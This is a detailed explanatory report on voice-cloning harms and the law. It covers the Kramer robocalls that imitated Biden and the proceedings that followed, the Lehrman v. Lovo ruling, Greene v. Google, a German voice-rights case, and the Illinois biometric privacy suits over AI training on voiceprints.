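Listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* were also consistently biased towards calling cloned voices human, though they did not rate AI voices as more human than real ones overall. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not make their answers more accurate. It suggests that longer, more specialised training might work.

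Listening for odd breathing or intonation is weak protection against a cloned voice. Calling back on a number found independently is safer because it does not depend on the voice. The number on the screen is unreliable because the caller can fake it too.

### What the law punished

On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC unanimously ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law bars calls to homes in an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent, with some exemptions. The FCC's headline said the ruling made AI voices in robocalls illegal (FCC, 2024). *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (Wiley, 2024) explains more carefully that such calls remain legal under the same restrictions as other artificial or prerecorded ones.

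Kramer's message was a recording, so the 1991 law already covered it. The ruling probably matters more for software that talks live to whoever answers, because a company using it could have argued that its calls were not prerecorded.

The FCC fined Kramer under another statute, the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids sending false caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm. The violation was the borrowed phone number. The cloned voice served as evidence that Kramer meant to deceive people, and as a reason for a heavier penalty. The FCC started from $1,000 a call, doubled it because the conduct was deliberate and harmful, and applied it to the 3,000 calls that its staff had checked:

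$1,000 × 2 × 3,000 = $6,000,000

At the same rate, all 9,581 calls would have cost about $19.2 million.

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for deception, under two laws that did not mention cloned voices. One forbade deterring people from voting by deceptive means, and the other covered anyone who places a call and "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate". According to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024), a grand jury indicted him on 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. The trial covered 11 of each.

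Kramer's lawyers called the primary a meaningless straw poll, as Ramer reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. The Democratic National Committee had removed New Hampshire from its early place in the calendar and had not sanctioned the vote. The lawyers also argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate. In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on every count. Juries do not explain their verdicts, so it is not known which argument persuaded this one, but the impersonation law fits a person pretending to be a candidate better than a recording of someone who was not on the ballot.

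Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, also sued Kramer. His acquittal did not protect him, because a civil claim only has to be proved more likely true than not. He never answered the suit, so the court accepted the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found that he had broken the Voting Rights Act, the 1991 robocall law and two state laws on political calls. Each voter was entitled to $500 under the robocall law and $2,000 under the state laws, and the magistrate judge tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. The district judge approved the report in the court's *Order* (2025).

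| Proceeding | Legal wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FCC against Kramer | False caller ID | $6 million fine, which he refused to pay |
| FCC against Lingo Telecom | Breaches of caller-ID rules | $1 million settlement |
| New Hampshire against Kramer | Voter suppression, impersonating a candidate | Acquittal |
| Voters and the League against Kramer | Voter intimidation, unlawful robocalls | $22,500 and a ban on repeating the conduct |

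Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the voters either, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The FCC's fine is the easier of the two to ignore because the Supreme Court held in June 2026 that such fines do not bind anyone until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The department has until September 2029, five years from the date of the order, to sue, and Kramer faces no penalty for waiting.

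None of these proceedings enforced Biden's rights in his own voice. Congress has been considering a federal right over digital replicas that would let the imitated person sue.

The FCC also tried to regulate the voice as well as the phone number. In September 2024 it published a proposal to define AI-generated calls (FCC, 2024), and its chairwoman said that callers should have to disclose an AI voice at the start. The agency has since shown signs of loosening regulation, Insurance Journal reports. Its 2026 proposals concentrate on carriers. One, from July, would tighten the database in which phone companies must file before they can send calls into American networks (FCC, 2026). Another would require companies to know more about the providers that pass calls to them. Rules like these could stop a caller like Kramer at the point where investigators caught him, but they would not affect fakes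 posted online.

### Counting the harm

Nobody has shown how many people stayed at home because of the call. Biden won the primary on write-in votes, and the three voters who sued had all recognised the call as fake and voted. The documented harms are smaller, such as the day the treasurer lost and the money the League spent telling voters that they could vote in both elections.

Estimates for impersonation in general are even less reliable. Lyu cites an estimate by the security company DeepStrike that online deepfakes grew from about 500,000 in 2023 to about 8 million in 2025, with annual growth of nearly 900%. These figures are inconsistent, since a sixteenfold rise over two years averages fourfold a year, or 300% annual growth. They also include faces and video. Lyu adds that some large retailers report more than 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day, but doesn't name the retailers or explain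 how they identify the calls.

Complaints to public agencies are a better starting point because they describe particular events. *V.O.I.C.E* (Sharma and Dudas, 2026) draws on 569 incidents from an AI incident database, the Federal Trade Commission and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, along with 2,221 Reddit discussions and direct reports from voice actors, internet personalities, political staff and members of the public. Its taxonomy is designed to show what kinds of harm occur and to whom, but it cannot give a rate because nobody knows how many cloned calls never lead to a complaint.

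Even a full set of complaints would be flawed, because victims often have to judge for themselves whether the voice was a clone. In a study by Barrington and colleagues, listeners mistook 39% of cloned voices for real ones and 33% of real voices for clones. A count based on such judgements would miss many cloned voices and include many impostors who used no cloning.

Sharma and Dudas also model how the risk changes with how much of a person's voice is public, how visible the person is, and what legal protection they have. Biden was about as exposed as anyone can be, but he also had a press office that could deny the call within a day and reporters ready to publish the denial. A town councillor whose meetings are on YouTube may have given a forger enough speech to work with, but has no press office to deny a fake.

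## Lehrman v. Lovo: voice actors whose recordings became products

In May 2024, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, sued Lovo over copies of their voices. Lovo, a company in Berkeley, California, sells computer-generated narration by subscription. The suit was a proposed class action, brought on behalf of everyone in the same position. On 10 July 2025, a federal judge ruled that most of their federal claims failed but that their main claims under New York law could go ahead.

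In his *Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge J. Paul Oetken ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the case. At this early stage, American judges assume that the facts in the complaint are true and decide only whether they would break any law. This section therefore gives the actors' account, although Lovo has admitted an important part of it.

### What Lovo told the actors

Both actors sold recordings through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. In October 2019 a user called "tomlsg" approached Sage, who asked what the recordings were for. The user said they were test scripts for radio advertisements and that only people inside the company would hear them. Sage asked for confirmation that they would not be broadcast, got the same answer and delivered them for $400. According to the complaint, tomlsg was Tom Lee, one of Lovo's founders.

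In May 2020 an anonymous user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, hired Lehrman to record scripts for "research purposes". Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the company would use them only for that research project and would not rearrange them. The user agreed, and Lovo paid $1,200.

On 11 July 2023 the two actors heard an episode of the podcast Deadline Strike Talk whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had helped produce the podcast, confirmed that the narration came from a paid Lovo subscription. Lovo was selling a clone of Lehrman's voice as "Kyle Snow" and a clone of Sage's as "Sally Coleman". The actors say Kyle Snow was the software's default voice. Lovo had also played one of Sage's original recordings alongside the clone of her voice in a pitch to investors and posted the presentation on YouTube.

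When the actors' lawyers objected, Lovo replied that it had made both characters from the Fiverr recordings, with full permission. It added that the voices sold poorly and that it had removed them, which the actors dispute. Lovo's admission that it had used their recordings spared the actors a difficult problem of proof.

### Why trademark law did not protect the voices

The Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute, allows lawsuits over names, symbols and other devices that mislead buyers about who made or endorsed a product. Courts have applied it to celebrities, as when Woody Allen sued over a lookalike in advertisements. Lovo argued that a voice alone could never qualify for protection and that the actors weren't famous enough. Oetken rejected both arguments but dismissed the claim because a trademark identifies where a product comes from, and the actors' clients were buying the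 voice itself.

The judge relied on an older case in which Babe Ruth's daughters, who held a trademark in the baseball player's name, sued the publisher of a calendar that included photographs of him. They lost because the photographs showed what was in the calendar, not who had made it. In the same way, Lehrman's voice is the content of a recording, however many people recognise it.

Oetken also worried about where the actors' theory would lead. Because the Lanham Act does not require intent to copy, their theory would have let Lehrman sue a newcomer who happened to sound like him. Owners can also transfer unregistered trademark rights. The explorer Jacques Cousteau signed his over to the Cousteau Society, which later went to court and stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her own business.

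Under this reasoning, a public figure could have a better chance of winning such a claim than a working narrator. If an advertiser used a clone of a famous broadcaster's voice to suggest an endorsement, the voice would function roughly as a trademark.

The actors' false advertising claim under the same statute also failed. Lovo had openly marketed the voices as clones, and Oetken held that a false claim to own the rights does not concern a product's nature or quality, which is what the statute covers.

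### Why copyright did not cover the imitation

Lehrman and Sage had registered copyrights in their recordings. Under the American statute, copyright in a sound recording covers the actual sounds on it, but not a new recording made entirely of other sounds, even if they "imitate or simulate" the original. A band with a licence for a song can therefore record a near-perfect copy of a famous version without infringing the copyright in the famous recording.

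Oetken applied the same rule to clones. Lovo's software produced new sounds with the actors' pitch, timbre and rhythm but different words. Copyright does not cover a voice itself, and he saw no reason to treat imitation by software differently from imitation by a person. He did not decide whether a clone that exactly recreated an existing recording, words included, would infringe. Since the clones did not infringe, the actors also lost their claim that Lovo had helped its customers infringe.

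Sage's claim over her original recording went forward. Lovo had copied part of the recording into the investor presentation, and its only plausible permission came from Fiverr's terms of service. Those terms let buyers use a voice-over for most purposes but required an extra payment for the right to promote a product with it. Lovo conceded that it had not made that payment.

The actors also claimed that Lovo infringed their copyrights by training its software on the recordings. Training involves copying files, which is a separate act from generating speech. Oetken dismissed this claim because the complaint didn't explain what training was or how it worked, but he let the actors try again. They filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases, and Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss the claim.

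Oetken never ruled on that request. Lovo had at first devoted a single sentence to fair use, the exception that permits some copying without permission, and he found that inadequate. He noted that a federal judge in California had just held that training a language model on books was fair use, but did not say whether the same would apply to voices.

Copyright therefore offers little protection to people whose voices end up in a public collection. Imitating a voice does not alone require a copyright licence, and speakers usually don't own the copyright in their interviews.

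### Why the New York claims survived

Section 50 of the New York Civil Rights Law forbids companies to use a living person's "name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice" for advertising or trade without first getting written consent. Section 51 lets that person sue. Oetken thought these sections suited the case much better than trademark or copyright law because they are meant to protect a person's identity.

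Lovo argued that because New York had added a rule on digital replicas of dead people in 2021, the legislature must have meant to leave out replicas of the living. Oetken disagreed, because New York's highest court had already held in 2018, in the actress Lindsay Lohan's case over a video-game character, that a computer-generated image could count as a portrait. He reasoned that the legislature had no need to repeat the point for living people, and he saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait". He also held that selling the clones under invented names did not defeat the claim against Lovo.

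Timing was a more serious obstacle. A claim under Section 51 expires one year after first publication, even if the victim learns of it later. Lovo had published material with the cloned voices well over a year before the actors sued in May 2024. But a new publication restarts the one-year period, and Lovo's software kept producing new speech in the actors' voices, so Oetken allowed the claim to continue. His reasoning would help anyone who discovers a clone late, if it is still in use.

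The statute covers only advertising and trade, and courts do not apply it to news or matters of public interest. Even in New York, it would probably not cover a call like Kramer's, because the call wasn't selling anything.

New York's consumer protection laws gave the actors another claim. Lovo had told subscribers that paid plans included full commercial rights to whatever they generated. Because Section 50 required the actors' written consent, subscribers received less than Lovo had promised and could face lawsuits themselves. Lehrman and Sage weren't Lovo customers, but Oetken let them sue as competitors who had lost work to a misleading offer.

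The contract claims were based on the Fiverr messages. New York requires a signed document for agreements that neither side can complete within a year, and Lovo had promised to limit its use of the recordings indefinitely. Lovo objected that its agents had not used their real names. Oetken found that the messages plausibly met the requirement because they set out the work, the price and the restrictions, and a username can serve as a signature.

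Oetken dismissed the actors' fraud claim, which rested on the same broken promises, because New York limits fraud damages to out-of-pocket losses and Lovo had paid the agreed price. He also dismissed their claims for unjust enrichment and for conversion, the wrongful taking of property, because Section 51 replaces them.

### Consent, and people who never made an agreement

Lehrman and Sage knowingly sold recordings of their voices but still had a case, because they had agreed only to particular uses. Oetken wrote that making test scripts for radio advertisements "self-evidently" did not include building a commercial AI model. He also accepted as plausible the actors' allegation that academic voice research does not include it.

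If Lehrman had delivered the files without asking questions, Fiverr's standard terms would have let Lovo use them for any purpose except commercials and similar advertising, and Lovo could have argued that this included training. Section 50 protects the speaker better by default because it requires a company to get written consent first.

People whose speech a company has scraped from the internet had no chance to ask anything. They would be in a weaker position on most of the claims that survived:

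| Claim | What Lehrman and Sage had | What a scraped speaker has |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Written promises about use | No promise to enforce |
| Copyright in the original recording | Sage's registered copyright | Usually nothing, since someone else owns the recording |
| Consumer protection | Customers lost to Lovo | A claim only if the speaker sells competing work |
| Sections 50 and 51 | Recognisable clones sold in New York without written consent | The same claim, if the same facts apply |

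A podcaster or actor whose recordings were scraped could therefore rely mainly on Sections 50 and 51. These sections apply much more readily to the sale of a voice clone than to an index used only for matching. A company that sold searches of its index might be using the voices for trade, but Oetken did not have to consider that. Illinois's biometric privacy law regulates an earlier step, the collection of a voiceprint.

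Speakers whose recordings were scraped from the internet may also struggle to prove it. Lovo admitted using the Fiverr recordings, but a company that trained on thousands of hours of online speech may not know whose voices it used, and the speakers are even less likely to find out.

### Lovo's bankruptcy

The case stopped before anyone decided whether Lovo had broken the law. Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy on 27 May 2026, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). In Chapter 7, a trustee sells a company's assets and divides the money among its creditors. The filing automatically blocks lawsuits against the company, and Oetken formally paused the case the next day. He also cancelled a 16 June hearing on the training claim.

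Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities estimate does not include a large award to the actors. They can still ask the bankruptcy court for a share of the assets or for permission to continue the suit. Lovo had boasted of using thousands of voices, and if only 1,000 voice actors split all the assets before any costs, each would get about $245.

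The bankruptcy filing also makes it harder to get the voices deleted. The automatic stay bars anyone from taking control of the company's property, which may include the Fiverr recordings, the clones and the trained software. The trustee could try to sell them.

Bankruptcy courts can order the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, who advises the judge on how a sale would affect people's privacy. In 2025 the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, which is also handling Lovo's case, did this before another company auctioned its assets. But Congress designed the role mainly to protect customers, and Lehrman and Sage were suppliers.

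The New York statute may be more useful to the actors. By Oetken's reasoning, a buyer who generated new speech in their voices for trade in New York would be making a new use and would need written consent. The stay generally protects only Lovo, so the actors could also sue subscribers who are still using the clones, though they would have to find those subscribers.

### Voices whose source is in dispute

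David Greene, a former host of National Public Radio's *Morning Edition*, sued Google in a California court in January 2026 over NotebookLM, which turns a user's documents into a podcast-style conversation between two artificial hosts. Greene says the male host has his voice. Unlike Lovo, Google denies using the plaintiff's recordings. A spokesman told The Washington Post (*He spent decades perfecting his voice. Now he says Google stole it*) that the voice was based on a professional actor whom Google had paid.

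Mao and Stein's complaint in *Greene v. Google* (2026) relies partly on voice matching. A forensic company compared the artificial host with recordings of Greene and reported a confidence of 53–60% on a scale from −100% to 100%, where the company treats anything above 50% as relatively strong evidence that two samples come from one speaker. The company found little or no similarity between the artificial host and other NPR presenters, and its chief executive concluded that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice.

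The scores do not justify that conclusion. They measure how alike two voices are, and an actor who naturally resembles Greene would also score highly. Listeners had already noticed the resemblance, so a fairly high score was likely whatever the source. Kato's tests on Japanese voice actors showed how easily an encoder can confuse similar professional voices. The comparison with other presenters is more useful, but it only shows that the host does not have a generic NPR voice. Google's records of the actor's sessions and the training data would be much better evidence.

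Greene may not need to prove that Google used his recordings. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled for the singer Bette Midler after Ford's advertising agency hired another singer to imitate her in a commercial. The court held that deliberately imitating a widely known voice to sell a product was wrong under California's judge-made common law. It also held that the state's publicity statute did not apply, because the voice in the commercial was not Midler's. Greene is suing under both the common law and the statute, and also claims unfair competition and unjust enrichment. If Google can show that the voice is an actor's, Greene's common-law claim will probably depend on whether Google meant the voice to sound like him.

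Coats (2026) reports in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* that by late October 2026 a judge had overruled Google's demurrer, an argument that Greene would have no legal claim even if his complaint were true. Greene's case can therefore continue, but he has not yet had to prove his allegations.

A German actor has already won a similar case. CMS's *Lehmann v. YouTube* identifies him as Manfred Lehmann, who dubs Bruce Willis's films into German. A YouTuber with about 190,000 subscribers had used an AI tool to generate a "heroic sounding voice" for two videos criticising the government, and several commenters recognised it as Lehmann's. On 20 August 2025 a Berlin court ordered the YouTuber to pay €4,000, according to PPC Land's *German court rules AI voice cloning violates personality rights*.

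The court held that Germany's general right of personality includes a person's right to their own voice. According to Hogan Lovells' summary, *Voice Actor v. YouTube Creator*, the court relied on the voice's resemblance to Lehmann's and on the many viewers who assumed that Lehmann was speaking. It rejected the YouTuber's defences of satire, artistic freedom and free speech. It also treated an AI imitation like one by a human impressionist, so the result did not depend on the recordings used to build the software.

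That approach would make Greene's case easier, since he could concentrate on what listeners believed. It is harder on people who use cloning tools. If the YouTuber asked only for a heroic voice, he may not have known that he was getting Lehmann's. Lovo's subscribers may likewise not have known whose voice they were using when they chose Kyle Snow.

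## Nine Illinois lawsuits over voiceprints in AI training

Judge Oetken let Lehrman and Sage's main claims go ahead because Lovo had cloned their voices and sold the clones. An Illinois law applies earlier, when a company first measures somebody's voice, even if it never imitates that person. In the week of 11 May 2026, seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators used that law to file nine proposed class actions against companies they say trained AI on their recordings.

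According to Meisel (2026), in *Tech giants sued over 'stealing' voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*, the defendants are Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google and its parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. None responded to Meisel's request for comment. The seven plaintiffs include Carol Marin, who reported on Chicago television for five decades, and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. Another plaintiff, the podcaster Alison Flowers, did not join the suits against Amazon and Apple, according to Common Dreams. No court has tested the plaintiffs' account, so the claims below about the companies' conduct are allegations.

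### What the Illinois law requires

The Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 protects "biometric identifiers": fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. It also protects information that a company derives from one of these and uses to identify someone. The legislature reasoned that people can replace a stolen Social Security number but not a stolen fingerprint. The act exempts financial institutions that federal privacy law already covers, so it doesn't apply to most American banks' voice logins.

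Section 15 imposes five duties on private companies:

| Subsection | Duty | Allegation against ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| 15(a) | Publish a schedule for keeping and destroying the data, and follow it | Its policy covers only its own users |
| 15(b) | Before collecting, explain the purpose and duration in writing and get a written release | It asked none of the plaintiffs |
| 15(c) | Do not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data | It sells products built on their voiceprints |
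| 15(d) | Do not disclose the data without consent, with a few exceptions | It passed on models that contain their voiceprints |
| 15(e) | Protect the data with the care that is reasonable in the industry | It protected their voiceprints inadequately |

People can sue without showing injury beyond the violation itself. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are greater. These damages have led to thousands of lawsuits, most over time clocks that read employees' fingerprints. Facebook paid $650 million in 2020 to settle one over face recognition.

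In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation, and White Castle, the restaurant chain in that case, estimated that it could owe its workers more than $17 billion. The legislature changed the rule in 2024, so a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, and the person can recover for it once. AI developers usually cut training recordings into short clips. If each clip were a separate violation, a narrator with 1,000 ten-second clips, less than three hours of speech, could claim between $1 million and $5 million.

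The plaintiffs want damages under each of the five subsections, or $5,000 a person at the lower rate and $25,000 at the higher one. To support this, their lawyers cite *Clay v. Union Pacific*, which the federal appeals court for Illinois decided on 1 April 2026. A class of 1,000 people could claim between $5 million and $25 million. ElevenLabs reported $500 million in annual recurring revenue in May 2026, so the damages would threaten the company only if the class were much larger.

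Texas and Washington also have laws that name voiceprints, but only each state's attorney general can enforce them. Texas obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024, according to Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026). Google later agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion over claims that included collecting voiceprints, according to the same firm's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026). Washington's definition leaves out data generated from audio recordings, so its law probably doesn't cover most AI training.

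### How the plaintiffs infer that ElevenLabs used their recordings

The Chicago law firm Loevy & Loevy filed the *Complaint* (2026) in *Amer v. Eleven Labs* on 11 May. According to the complaint, none of the seven plaintiffs had ever used ElevenLabs' service. They believe the company took their recordings from podcast, audiobook and news sites, extracted a voiceprint from each, and built those voiceprints into the models it sells.

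Lovo admitted using Lehrman's and Sage's recordings, but ElevenLabs has made no such admission, so the plaintiffs have to infer it. They give six reasons:

1. A commercial synthesiser that works in over 70 languages needs large amounts of long recordings with one identifiable speaker.
2. Their own work fits that description, since it is professional speech recorded over many hours.
3. It was available on the kinds of site from which earlier plaintiffs accused ElevenLabs of taking audio.
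4. ElevenLabs added checks on voice cloning soon after its launch in January 2023 and later set up a licensing scheme for celebrities, which the plaintiffs read as recognition that it had trained without consent.
5. It has never disclosed what speech it trained on.
6. The recordings were labelled with the speakers' names and their connection to Illinois.

Most of this would be true of any professional speaker in Illinois with work online. It shows that ElevenLabs could have used the recordings and might have wanted to, but not that it did. For example, the podcaster Yohance Lacour's series *You Didn't See Nothin'* won a 2024 Pulitzer Prize, which honours work from 2023. The series therefore probably came out too late for the models that ElevenLabs launched in January 2023, though ElevenLabs could have used it for later models.

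An earlier lawsuit offers more specific evidence. In August 2024, two voice actors alleged that ElevenLabs had made two of its default voices, "Bella" and "Adam", from their audiobooks. ElevenLabs settled a year later on confidential terms, which isn't an admission. But the actors were complaining about particular voices that people could hear and compare, while the seven journalists and narrators don't identify such a voice.

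Their lawyers also point out that the company says its music generator was "trained on licensed data" but has not said the same about speech. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion. American judges tend to accept inferences more readily when only the defendant holds the records, although they still require a plausible claim. Yelovets concludes in *When a voice becomes data* that companies should record where voice data comes from and what happens to it. A developer with such records could show whether the suspicion was correct.

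Another obstacle is that Illinois laws generally don't apply to conduct outside the state, and ElevenLabs is based in New York. The plaintiffs reply that they spoke in Illinois, published from there, and were listed under their own names with their Illinois connections. If a judge accepts this argument, developers would be responsible for finding out where the people in their training data live.

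### Does training produce a voiceprint?

Loevy & Loevy argue that nobody can train a modern speech synthesiser on many people's voices without extracting voiceprints, because the network has to learn what distinguishes one voice from another and store that information somewhere. It might be stored in an embedding of each recording, in an encoder that makes embeddings on demand, in a learned space of possible voices, or across the model's parameters.

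The plaintiffs have not seen inside ElevenLabs's system. They rely on how such systems usually work, on the earlier lawsuit and on the company's privacy documents, one of which describes its software as analysing speech to form a "distinct voice model". They also cite the policy on biometric technology of I-CAR, a customer, which uses the word "voiceprint". A customer's choice of word is weak evidence. The privacy documents are about people who use the service, so they are relevant to training only if training and cloning use the same component. The system that Jia and colleagues built at Google in 2018 did use the same component for both, but ElevenLabs's design may be different.

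BIPA does not define "voiceprint". Google proposed a definition in its June motion to dismiss *Kogon v. Google*, a similar suit by musicians over Google's music generator, Lyria. Relying on a legal dictionary and an opinion of the Illinois attorney general, Google (2026) defined a voiceprint as a record of what sets one person's voice apart from everyone else's, which can be used to identify that person. It argued that the musicians had not shown that either part of this definition was met.

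Whether that is right depends on what a developer's software computes at each stage.

Many speech systems start by turning each clip into a spectrogram, a table of the sound's intensity at each time and frequency. Google objected that the musicians never accused it of collecting the "time, frequency, and intensity components" of anyone's voice, but a developer who used spectrograms would seem to satisfy that part of the old definition. However, a spectrogram also contains the words, the background noise and any music. If it counted as a voiceprint, a great deal of ordinary audio processing would need written consent.

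Google compared its training to PhotoDNA, software that gives each photograph uploaded to the social network X its own code. In 2024 Judge Sunil Harjani, who also presides over the musicians' case, dismissed a BIPA claim over PhotoDNA because a code for a whole photograph need not measure the faces in it. The comparison works well for audio codes, which describe everything in a clip. Some systems also compute a speaker embedding, and there the comparison is weak because the embedding describes the speaker whatever the words are. An embedding from a verification encoder is what a voice-matching system keeps on file.

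The plaintiffs have a good argument against a developer that computed speaker embeddings, but a much weaker one against a developer whose model takes audio directly as a prompt and may never compute an embedding. "Necessarily" is therefore too strong for what they can show. Their last alternative, information spread across the model's parameters, is broad enough to cover nearly any model trained on speech.

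A trained model is harder to call a voiceprint, because it probably has no separate entry for each of the hundreds of thousands of people it was trained on. A good clone of Marin would not show that she had been in the training data, since the 2018 system could copy people it had never trained on. Default voices such as "Bella" give the plaintiffs a better case, because the service must keep some description of each voice to reproduce it.

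Google also argued that the musicians had not found a single voiceprint in Magenta RealTime, a published relative of Lyria with 800 million parameters that anyone can inspect. This is a fair challenge to the claim that the finished model stores voiceprints, but it doesn't answer the claim about collection, because the duty in section 15(b) arises before a company obtains the data. A developer that computed an embedding and deleted it a second later might still have needed a release.

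Google also noted that, by the musicians' own description, the recordings were stripped of names, cut up and mixed together. This protects speakers less than it seems to, because matching software can often link a clip of a few seconds to another recording of the same person, as Shangguan and colleagues' tests showed, and that recording may be labelled with a name. But somebody has to make the comparison, and a developer of a speech synthesiser has little reason to.

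Even if training produces voiceprints, some of the five claims may fail. Google argued that section 15(c) forbids trading in biometric data but not selling a product developed with such data. It also argued that the musicians had not identified anyone who received their data, as 15(d) would require, or any industry standard for their 15(e) claim. If only the claims under 15(a) and 15(b) survived against ElevenLabs, the most each person could recover in fixed damages would fall from $25,000 to $10,000.

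### Does the data have to identify anyone?

Earlier voiceprint suits mostly concerned companies that allegedly used voices to recognise people. Meisel reports that in 2023 the grocer Whole Foods paid $300,000, about $900 each, to settle with 330 warehouse workers who said it had verified their identities by voice. It was the first BIPA settlement over voiceprints. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's*, a customer alleged that a drive-through ordering system recognised returning customers. According to Kaamel's summary, a judge held in 2022 that pitch, accent or volume individually could not identify anyone, but that an acoustic model's measurements, allegedly used to pick out customers, plausibly could.

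Such a claim can still fail after the court reviews the evidence. Callers to the financial company John Hancock alleged that Amazon's call-centre service had voiceprinted them with Pindrop's technology. The US District Court for the District of Delaware allowed the section 15(b) claim to proceed past the motion to dismiss, then ruled for Amazon at summary judgment, when a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough to need a trial.

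A developer training a synthesiser usually does not care who is speaking, and Google considers that decisive. It cites *Zellmer v. Meta*, a 2024 ruling by a federal appeals court in California on "face signatures", strings of numbers that Meta computed from photographs. The court held that they were not biometric identifiers because they could not be used to identify the plaintiff.

*Delgado v. Meta* is the most useful guide to how this applies to voices. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois user of Facebook and Messenger, says that Meta collected her voiceprint from audio she sent. Meta replied that the recordings it collected are not voiceprints and that it never used them to identify her. In a 2025 dispute over evidence, the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted Meta's further argument that BIPA does not cover technology that could create other data from a recording and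 then use that data to identify someone.

In May 2026 Judge Susan Illston refused Meta summary judgment, and the court unsealed her decision the following month, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* quotes her as writing that it did not matter whether Meta had identified Delgado from her voice, because "BIPA applies if it could". Delgado had evidence that Meta could link recordings to accounts and use probabilistic matching, which was enough to leave the question for trial. Illston also rejected the argument that a voiceprint exists only if a person formally enrols by giving a voice sample under their name.

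Meta asked for an immediate appeal, but Illston refused in July because *Zellmer* had already settled the test, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026). The precedent therefore helped a defendant whose numbers could not be used to identify the plaintiff, but it did not end this case, where they perhaps could be.

If the Illinois judges follow Illston, ElevenLabs may have a harder time than Google has in the musicians' case. The plaintiffs' recordings were on websites under their names, and ElevenLabs already checks whether a customer's live voice matches the uploaded samples. A company needs recordings, names and matching software to identify a speaker, but the plaintiffs would still have to show that ElevenLabs had combined all three.

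Illston's test has a problem if taken literally, because anyone who keeps an archive of named podcasts could download a good matching encoder and identify the speakers. She declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint. A sensible line would require that a company has computed numbers specific to the speaker and has a practical way to connect them to a person. That would cover training that used speaker embeddings of named narrators, but not an untouched archive.

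Her decision does not bind the judges in Chicago, and they may disagree with one another. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of BIPA Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) shows that in late May Judge Seeger had the ElevenLabs and Meta suits and Judge Perry had the one against Alphabet. It also lists three suits against Fireflies.AI, whose software transcribes meetings. Those may be easier to prove than the training cases, since a transcript that shows who said what depends on telling the speakers apart.

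### Consent hidden in terms of service

Delgado's suit continued, but in September 2026 a California judge dismissed another case against Meta, which claimed that the company secretly took voiceprints from users of its messaging services. When he opened his account, the plaintiff had agreed to let Meta use his data, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*. He lived in California and had sued under an anti-hacking law, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026).

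The two outcomes are consistent. An anti-hacking law prohibits unauthorised access, so a broad permission in the terms of service can be a complete defence. BIPA requires written notice of the specific purpose and duration, and then a release from the speaker. A user who has accepted a general clause on data use may not have given such a release.

Meta had also relied on its terms, which chose California law, to argue that BIPA did not apply to Delgado. Illston decided in February 2024 that Illinois law applied anyway, Courthouse News reported. She reasoned that if California law applied, Illinois would lose its biometric protections for its residents entirely, while California would lose very little if it did not.

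None of this helps ElevenLabs against people who never accepted its terms. Google is better placed because it owns YouTube, and it argued in the musicians' case that they had granted it a broad licence when they uploaded their songs. That argument fits a musician with a YouTube channel better than it fits Marin, whose reports belong to television stations' archives. An archive can license its copyright in a news report, but BIPA requires a release from the speaker or her legally authorised representative.

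These plaintiffs turned to BIPA partly because copyright had given Lehrman and Sage little protection against imitation. Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law that biometric claims could also avoid the fair use defence, according to ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*. Google argues that the musicians' privacy complaint is really a copyright complaint, and that federal copyright law overrides it. That argument seems less convincing against a speaker with no copyright in the recording, because her complaint is about the measurement of her voice.

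The plaintiffs in the ElevenLabs case have a second Illinois claim, under the state's right of publicity law, which has covered unauthorised digital replicas since January 2025. They have not pointed to any output in their own voices, which is a difficulty for this claim. Google made the same objection to the musicians, and also argued that the law applies only when a person's identity helps to sell something.

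### Early rulings

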